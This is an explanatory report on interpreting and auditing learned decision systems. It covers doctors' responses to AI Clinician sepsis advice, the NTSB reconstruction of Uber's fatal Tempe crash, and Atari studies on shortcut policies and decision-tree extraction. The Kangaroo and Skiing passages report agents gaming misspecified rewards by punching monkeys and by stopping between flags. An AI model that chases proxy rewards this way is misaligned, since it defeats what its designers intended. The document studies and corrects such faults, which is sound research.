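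Nagendran and colleagues could not tell whether the advice improved prescriptions, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) addressed this problem by including deliberately unsafe advice. In this later study, 19 intensive care doctors treated simulated patients in a hospital's training suite while a device tracked where they looked. Each doctor prescribed doses, then saw a safe or an unsafe AI recommendation with one of four types of explanation, and could change the prescription.

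The doctors looked significantly more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look appreciably more at the explanations that came with unsafe advice, whichever type of explanation they saw. As in the earlier experiment, their opinion of the explanations was a poor guide to their behaviour, since it did not correlate with how long they looked at them. Eye movements are an imperfect measure of thought, but if the explanations had helped doctors work out what was wrong with a dose, the doctors would probably have looked at them more when the advice was unsafe.

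*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports a related simulation in which 38 doctors rejected about nine in ten unsafe recommendations and three in ten safe ones. They did far better than the people who priced apartments, but the explanations don't seem to be the reason. The doctors knew what a reasonable dose was and had chosen their own before they saw the policy's.

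This result is encouraging about doctors' ability to catch strange actions, but it is little evidence about whether they would catch wrong values. Researchers can plant unsafe advice only if experts agree that it is unsafe, and such advice is the easiest kind to catch. Most doctors would not notice a policy that consistently recommended slightly too little fluid. Such a policy might also shift their prescriptions, as the AI Clinician's advice did in the experiment with 86 doctors.

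### From simulation to patients

In these studies, the developers and their critics worked with past records, and the doctors worked with past cases or simulated patients, so no policy's advice affected a real patient's care. The studies therefore provide no evidence that the AI Clinician's faults have hurt anyone or that its advice has saved a life.

In November 2023 Nagendran and colleagues mentioned an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician, one that follows new patients. As of October 2026, it is unconfirmed whether its results have been published or whether any learned dosing policy for sepsis is in routine use. OVISS, a study of when to start a second vasopressor, appears to have estimated the benefit of a learned policy from the records of past patients, and so to have faced the same problem of judging a policy by clinicians' decisions. *Transforming sepsis management*,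 a 2025 review, nevertheless describes OVISS as a prospective validation in real intensive care units.

Researchers can study the policy prospectively without letting it influence treatment. Li and colleagues propose a "shadow mode", much like the silent tests of Epic's sepsis model, in which researchers compare the doses the software recommends with the doses doctors choose, given the same patient history. This could reveal many more strange doses. But to find out whether the value estimates are right, researchers would have to randomly assign patients to doctors with or without the software's advice and count how many in each group survive.

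## The fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car

A doctor has time to question the AI Clinician's advice, but a self-driving car can injure someone within seconds of a mistake. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

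The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### Learned parts and hand-written rules

The car had radars, cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its software first detected objects, then classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", predicted its path, and planned the car's movements around that path.

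The NTSB does not specify which stages Uber had trained on data. Developers normally use machine learning to classify objects, because it's very hard to write rules that tell a bicycle from a car in a cloud of laser points. The later stages followed rules that a person can read, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes:

- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane has the goal of travelling along that lane.
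- An object classified as "other" has no goal, and the software treats it as stationary.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk has no goal either, but the software can predict a path from the person's speed if it keeps classifying them as a pedestrian.
- When an object's classification changes, the software ignores its earlier positions.
- If preventing a collision would take very hard braking, the car waits one second before it acts.
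- If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could not prevent the collision, the car does not use it to soften the impact.

Under these rules, the car could have predicted Herzberg's path if the classifier had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the timeline that the NTSB built from the car's data. The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left.

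| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
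| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and starts the one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Driver takes the wheel |

The software could have predicted the collision without identifying what Herzberg was. Judging by the lane widths, she crossed at roughly 5 feet a second, so she moved about 7 feet towards the car's lane between the first detection and the reading at 4.2 seconds. Extending that path would have put her in front of the car as it arrived. But the software discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed, so it kept treating her as a new, stationary object.

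The misclassifications may have come from a learned component, but the NTSB expected a system under development to make such errors. The more serious design faults were in the rules, which made the car's prediction of an object's path depend on a stable classification and didn't allow for a person trying to cross outside a crosswalk.

### The wait before braking

Uber added the one-second wait because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The wait gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. However, the car alerted the driver only when the wait ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

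Removing the wait would probably not have saved Herzberg. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 73 feet away from her and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. By a rough calculation, a car that started braking at once within these limits would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of increase to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have lowered the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Predicting her path earlier would have helped much more.

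### The driver as the last safeguard

Uber relied on the safety driver to handle emergencies that the software could not. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The driver looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. During the trip, she looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

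Uber had removed two other safeguards. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

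The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. People are very poor at watching for failures in automation, and they tend to get worse when it seldom fails. A fault analysis that covered only the software would have missed these problems, which is one reason to analyze the hazards of whole systems, as the Delft study of Rotterdam's welfare model did.

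### How investigators reconstructed the crash

Investigators could explain the crash in this detail because the car had stored the results of its intermediate stages, including each classification and predicted path. Uber gave the investigators a playback of the data. KJZZ's *Preliminary Report* (2018) includes an image from the investigation that shows the lanes, the car's path and the distance to the bicycle in different colours.

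These records are more trustworthy than a post hoc explanation in one respect, because they contain the values that the planning software actually used. They are also much more informative than the video. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, but the records show that radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. Someone who had only the video might conclude that the car had no time to react. The driver told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had recorded no interaction for the previous 19 minutes.

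But the records did not show why the classifier took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Investigators also had to know the software's rules, including the one that discarded earlier positions, to interpret the rest of the records. Uber could easily supply those rules, since its self-driving division's chief of staff belonged to the group that examined the automation. The NTSB could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's own recorders, but these held nothing about how Uber's software had classified Herzberg.

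The reconstruction led to repairs. Uber's software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The new version also included other changes, so the result does not show which repair mattered most.

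### Whether an earlier review would have found the faults

Uber had many chances to find these faults before the crash. Its cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they had met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the software was driving. The NTSB describes such encounters as routine in one passage and occasional in another. Engineers could have searched the stored data for objects whose classification kept changing, and compared each object's predicted path with its actual position two seconds later. For a pedestrian crossing as Herzberg did, that comparison would have shown that an object the software treated as stationary had moved about 10 feet.

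Anyone who read the rules could have found the missing goal without the records, by asking how the rules handled a pedestrian in the middle of a block. Uber clearly knew that people cross there, since its closed-course training for safety drivers used motorised dummies and covered pedestrians who crossed away from crosswalks. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some technical changes before the crash, though the NTSB doesn't say whether these included changes to the faulty rules.

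A general review probably would not have been enough. Fifty thousand trips make more than half a million miles of driving, too much for anyone to watch in full. In most of it, a changing classification would have done no harm, because the object stayed out of the car's way. If the classifier consistently recognised a person as a pedestrian, the software could predict their path from their speed, so many encounters away from crosswalks would have looked normal. Attentive drivers may also have taken over before the worst failures appeared. Uber's accident history gave little warning. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting Uber's, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian.

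Even a very readable record might have gone unread at Uber. Every test car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. When they did, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the videos of the driver in the Tempe crash. Uber's self-driving division also had no safety department or formal safety plan.

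A targeted search of the records would probably have exposed the lost positions, and a careful reader of the rules could have spotted the missing goal. But storing readable records was not enough to get either problem noticed.

### What scenario tests would have added

A scenario test puts the car in a chosen situation and checks what it does. Uber could have tested its software with the dummies it already used to train drivers. After the crash, the British organisation Thatcham Research ran a similar test on a standard Volvo of the same model, using a dummy that crossed the road while pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Scenario tests don't require an interpretable model, and they check the classifier, the rules and the brakes together.

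The test would have exposed the fault, however, only if it included the real classifier and realistic sensor data, because the fault appeared only when the classification kept changing. If Uber had simulated a person crossing and told the planning software at every moment that this was a pedestrian, the software could have predicted a path from the person's speed and passed the test. Someone would also have had to think of testing a pedestrian with a bicycle. Records from real driving could have helped testers choose such cases by showing which objects the classifier labeled inconsistently.

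Scenario tests can also measure the side effects of a repair. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second wait, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. The result does not show whether the same change would be safe at higher speeds.

### Controllers that go straight from sensors to steering

Some self-driving systems use a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. Such an end-to-end controller does not have to produce a label like "bicycle" or a predicted path. If one had driven the car in Tempe, investigators might have had only the sensor data, the commands, and millions of internal numbers with no clear meaning.

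They could still have rerun the controller on altered recordings, for example with the bicycle removed, to find out what changed its response. A developer can also train an end-to-end controller to report the objects it detects. But the controller's steering may not depend on that report, so it could correctly report a pedestrian while the car drove on for unrelated reasons.

Other methods build an explanation from the outside. *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) creates a simpler model of a car's behaviour without access to its software. People can ask this model what the car intends to do in a given situation, or why it would take a certain action. This may help with common situations, but a rare one like Herzberg's crossing would provide few examples to learn from. *AVD2* (2025) uses video to generate descriptions of accidents, their causes and ways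 to prevent them. Given the Tempe video, such a program could describe the visible crash but not the earlier radar detection or the discarded positions, which the video does not show. Researchers have also rewritten learned controllers as readable decision trees, mostly for much simpler tasks than driving.

*A Multi-Layered Research Framework for Human-Centered AI* (2025) argues that self-driving cars should give explanations while they drive, since existing explanations mainly help people diagnose errors afterwards. Explanations during the drive would not have helped much in Tempe once the software had detected the emergency, because the driver would have had 1.2 seconds to read them and act, and was looking elsewhere.

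### Recording rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must use simulations, track tests and road trials to show that a system drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor its performance after launch and fit every vehicle with a system that stores safety-relevant data for oversight.

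WAM expected the global rules to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The two dates may refer to different regulations. China is also writing mandatory national standards based on the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

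The data that the storage system has to keep matters a great deal to investigators. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal from May to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a crash, to seven seconds after it. That would cover the whole Tempe timeline, but images alone would have shown Herzberg for only about the last two seconds. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) notes that in February the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK had proposed wording on "detected objects". It is unconfirmed whether the final rules require a car to store how it classified each object and where it expected the object to go.

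Published summaries of the rules cover testing, monitoring and recording, but include no duty to explain a car's decision to someone it has injured. If cars recorded only around triggering events, a near miss might leave no record, which would make it harder to find a fault before anyone is hurt. UN Regulation No. 185 governs the approval of vehicles, so it may not cover prototypes like Uber's. When Uber was testing in Arizona, the state did not require companies to apply for permission or submit a safety plan.

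## Learned controllers in Pong and Ms. Pac-Man

Researchers often study faults in learned policies with video games, because it is usually clear what a good player should do and failures hurt nobody. They can also change one thing in a game, such as hiding an opponent, and rerun the same policy, which is rarely possible with real patients or pedestrians.

### An agent that followed the wrong paddle

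In the Atari game Pong, two players move paddles up and down opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained several agents (programs that follow a learned policy) to play against the game's built-in opponent. The conventional agents were deep neural networks that took the last four screen images as input, and they won by an average of 16.4 points out of a possible 21.

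In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6 per cent. An agent can therefore play well by lining its paddle up with the opponent's and largely ignoring the ball. The opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers on the screen. The reward depends only on points, and following the paddle wins about as many as following the ball, so training does not favour following the ball.

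The high score hid the fault because it came from games against the same opponent. Importance maps, a form of feature attribution that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence an action, didn't reveal it either. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. The maps would look the same whether the controller watched the opponent's paddle to aim past it, as a good player might, or used the paddle as a substitute for the ball.

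Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle while it went on playing. The deep agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, which loses by 20.7 points. But the networks never saw a screen without that paddle in training, and this alone might lower their scores. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) reports that many policies also fail when the paddle stays visible but freezes after each return.

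### Objects, relations and a decision tree

The researchers first noticed the problem in a different agent, which they had designed so that a person could read each stage of its decisions:

1. An object extractor lists the ball and the paddles, with each one's position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
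3. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these quantities, selects an action.

When the researchers followed the tree's path to one of its actions, they found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and not on the ball, which anyone who knows Pong would question. This led them to examine the opponent's movements, discover the correlation and test the deep agents. They could have exposed the deep agents' fault by hiding the opponent, without any readable agent, but the tree gave them a reason to try it.

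The agent was also easy to repair because it was readable. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, which deleted every relation involving it, and retrained the agent. The retrained agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. The researchers also describe a narrower option, deleting only the vertical distance between the paddles.

| Player | Average score in ordinary Pong |
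|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Deep agent | 16.4 |
| Readable agent, before the repair | 17.2 |
| Readable agent, after the repair | 17.5 |

The three trained agents' ordinary scores differ by no more than the variation between runs. The repair therefore did not measurably lower the score, but the score also cannot be used to tell the repaired agent from the faulty one.

Kohler and colleagues made a similar repair without retraining. They converted a tree into a short computer program, found that one of its six tests used the opponent's height, and replaced it with the ball's height. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer did worse when the opponent froze.

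Hiding an object from an agent works only if the agent can perform well without seeing it. In Pong, the agent can win with steep shots that the opponent rarely reaches, wherever the opponent is. If a driving policy learned to follow the car ahead instead of the traffic lights, its engineers couldn't repair it by hiding other cars, because it needs to detect them to drive safely.

The method also assumes a working object extractor. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects from the game's memory, which produces almost no errors. They also tested agents with 5 per cent of detections missing and small random errors in position, and performance dropped noticeably in only one of nine games. But the agents in that test chose their actions with a neural network, so the result doesn't show how well the trees would perform with such errors.

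### Agents with the wrong reward

In other games, the fault was in the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. The reward was a wrong target, like the medical costs that the American care-management score predicted, and anyone watching the agent play could see the problem. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the readable agent then completed the level.

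In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for bringing them to the surface. After Kohler and colleagues added a single rule for when to surface, the agent saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent.

But people can make a new mistake when they correct a reward. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues wanted an agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they rewarded it for being close to the flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and they had to add a reward for speed to keep it moving.

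### Guessing an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man

The people who found the Pong fault had built the agent themselves. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether 100 people from an online recruitment site could work out an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards:

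- eating dots;
- eating energy pills and ghosts;
- surviving as long as possible;
- losing a life as quickly as possible.

Each participant saw 16 explained situations, four for each of four explanation methods, and chose one of the four goals each time, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The last two columns of the table combine answers that participants marked "confident" or "very confident".

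| Explanation | Correct | Share of answers given confidently | Correct when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

The two methods that showed the future did better because one action usually fits several goals. An agent might turn left to eat a dot, reach a pill or escape a ghost, and the next few seconds often show which. The expected rewards mainly helped participants identify the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Only that agent's expected rewards were negative, so participants could recognise it from a minus sign, and did so about half the time. They identified the other three goals correctly only about 30 per cent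 of the time.

With the influence maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, neural networks rely on different parts of the screen from the ones people consider important.

Participants' confidence rose with their accuracy for the video, but it was a poor guide to accuracy for the descriptions. When they were very confident about a described action, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. They also rated the descriptions almost as highly as the video for helping them understand the goal (3.50 versus 3.56 out of 5), although they were right only about half as often with the descriptions.

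The agent that tried to lose a life is the study's closest example of a faulty policy. Even with the video, participants recognised it in only 45 of 100 answers. Developers might do better, though participants' prior knowledge of AI or of the game didn't predict their accuracy. Some participants also found the instructions confusing. No group simply watched the agents play, so the study can't show whether any of these explanations is better than watching.

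### What researchers try to explain

Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that develops such methods. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by what they explain. They counted 192 papers on whole policies, 105 on single actions, 17 on the learning process, 11 on single episodes and only 3 on the agent's objective, which is what the Ms. Pac-Man participants had to identify. User studies are also uncommon. Towers and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers included one.

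Rachum and colleagues found no method that explains a recurring behaviour chosen by the user. They imagine a music service that plays the same song for 10 per cent of all requests. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, so explaining any one of them would not reveal the fault.

The paper proposes turning a behaviour into a number that depends only on the policy. For example, an engineer could measure how readily a robotaxi brakes hard near cyclists by averaging its probability of hard braking over a fixed set of recorded encounters. If the policy's probabilities in four encounters are 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the measure is 0.4. The engineer could then look for the training data that raised it. The paper describes how three existing methods could be adapted to find that data, but it doesn't implement or test them.

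### Copying a neural policy into a tree

Trees are hard to train directly by reward, so researchers usually train a neural network first and then copy it. The best-known method is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It builds on an earlier method called DAGGER, which repeats four steps:

1. Let the current tree play, and record the situations it meets.
2. Look up what the neural network would do in each of them.
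3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones.
4. Fit a new tree.

The tree has to play the game itself because its mistakes lead to situations the network would never reach. A tree fitted only to the network's games would have no examples of how to recover.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is costly. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight as

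weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the network's estimate of the value of situation s if it plays on as usual, and min Q(s, a) is its estimate of the value after the worst possible action. If the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, V is 0.9 and the worst action has a value of −0.9, the weight is 1.8. If the ball is far away, V is still 0.9 and the worst action has a value of 0.85, the weight is 0.05. The first situation counts 36 times as much when VIPER fits the tree.

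The size of a decision tree matters because one with hundreds of questions is too long for people to read in practice. VIPER produced trees a tenth the size of DAGGER's on its developers' own version of Pong, but Kohler and colleagues found no such advantage on the original Atari game. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees don't offer the best balance of size and performance.

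Anything proved about the tree applies to the system in use if the tree replaces the neural network, but the tree is only a post hoc explanation if the network still controls the game.

### Proving that a tree never misses

A small invented tree for Pong shows how such a proof works:

- If the ball is more than 3 pixels above the middle of the paddle, move up.
- If it is more than 3 pixels below, move down.
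- Otherwise, stay.

Suppose the paddle is 16 pixels tall and moves 4 pixels per step, while the ball rises or falls by at most 2. Let d be the ball's height above the middle of the paddle. The paddle is in line with the ball whenever d is between −8 and 8.

| d now | Action | d after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 | Up | −3 to 6 |
| −3 to 3 | Stay | −5 to 5 |
| −8 to −3 | Down | −6 to 3 |

Every range in the last column lies between −8 and 8, so a paddle that is in line with the ball stays in line, except possibly at the edges of the screen. Computers can check larger trees in a similar way, because each path through a tree covers a simple range of inputs and leads to one action. According to *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, verification is orders of magnitude more scalable for such trees than for neural networks.

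*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* proves that a decision tree never loses a toy version of Pong. The researchers didn't have the equations of motion for the Atari version, so they could check only robustness, meaning that small changes in the inputs do not change the action. They also calculated the region around the upright position in which a tree keeps a pole stable on a moving cart. That result relies on an approximation of the physics.

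A valid proof can also support the wrong policy. Suppose the invented tree tracks the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, and that paddle also moves at most 2 pixels per step. By the same calculation, the agent's paddle stays within 6 pixels of the opponent's height. In a model of the game where the opponent is always within 2 pixels of the ball, it follows that the agent never misses. But the agent will still fail when an opponent stops moving.

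### Explained safety constraints

Instead of making the whole policy readable, engineers can surround it with constraints. A shield is a program that blocks any action whose risk of breaking a safety rule is above a chosen limit. It calculates the risk from a model of the world:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′)

P is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and risk(s′) is the chance of breaking the rule from s′ if every later action is the safest available.

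Shields are usually tables too large for anyone to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains them with small trees. One tree sorts situations by how dangerous they are, and a second shows which actions the shield allows in the current situation. For a blocked action, a third tree shows what could follow. In the paper's example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. Keeping its speed would take the vehicle to position 5, where braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the shield allows only braking.

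For a simulated three-lane highway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. The first tree had 57 nodes and the second averaged 45. For an aircraft taxiing along a centreline, the table had 1,105 entries, and the trees had 21 and 6 nodes.

A shield works without anyone reading it, which is useful when an operator has about a second to react, as in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Engineers can study the first tree before the system goes into use. But the shield is only as safe as its model of the world. If the model has pedestrians crossing only at crosswalks, the shield may let a car keep driving towards someone crossing elsewhere. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by tree size and left a user study for future work.

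### Explaining robots and industrial controllers

*Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (Yin, Lam and Watson, 2026) describes a method for explaining existing controllers, including hand-designed ones. The method runs the controller in many situations and fits if-then rules to its outputs. A language model then turns the rules into a written report. For a controller that balances a pendulum on a cart, nine rules showed that the controller responds mainly to how fast the pendulum is rotating and less to how far it leans.

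Their results also show that an explanation of a controller needs testing over time, because small mistakes in the wrong places can add up over many steps. One set of rules reproduced the controller's individual outputs near a chosen starting point about 20 times as accurately as the general rules did. But when these rules controlled the pendulum, its angle followed the original path no more closely than it did under the general rules. After the researchers added training examples from outside that region, the rules reproduced individual outputs slightly less accurately, but the error in the angle fell to about a seventh.

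Yin and colleagues also applied the method to a small wheeled robot that avoids obstacles, and compared the method with SHAP and LIME. The user in the pendulum case was an imagined engineer, so the study doesn't show whether a real engineer would find a fault using these explanations.

### From games to physical systems

The Pong fault could easily occur in a physical system. Sensors often provide overlapping information, and a policy may rely on the wrong source without losing any reward in training. Engineers can check for this by breaking the correlation in a simulator or on a test track, as researchers did in Pong by freezing the opponent. Researchers cannot do this with the hospital records used to build the AI Clinician, where the effects of treatment and illness are mixed.

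Readable trees also become harder to build as the task gets more complicated. Kohler and colleagues' 64-node programs matched or beat the neural networks on six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks at controlling two simulated robots but failed on two others, which had to balance on legs. Real machines must also handle sensor errors and objects that nobody thought to include in the list.

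The researchers who read the Pong decision tree knew that a player should watch the ball. Engineers have similar knowledge of many physical tasks, such as steering around a pedestrian, and could recognise a suspicious rule. Doctors reading a policy for treating sepsis often lack such knowledge, because they disagree about the right dose.
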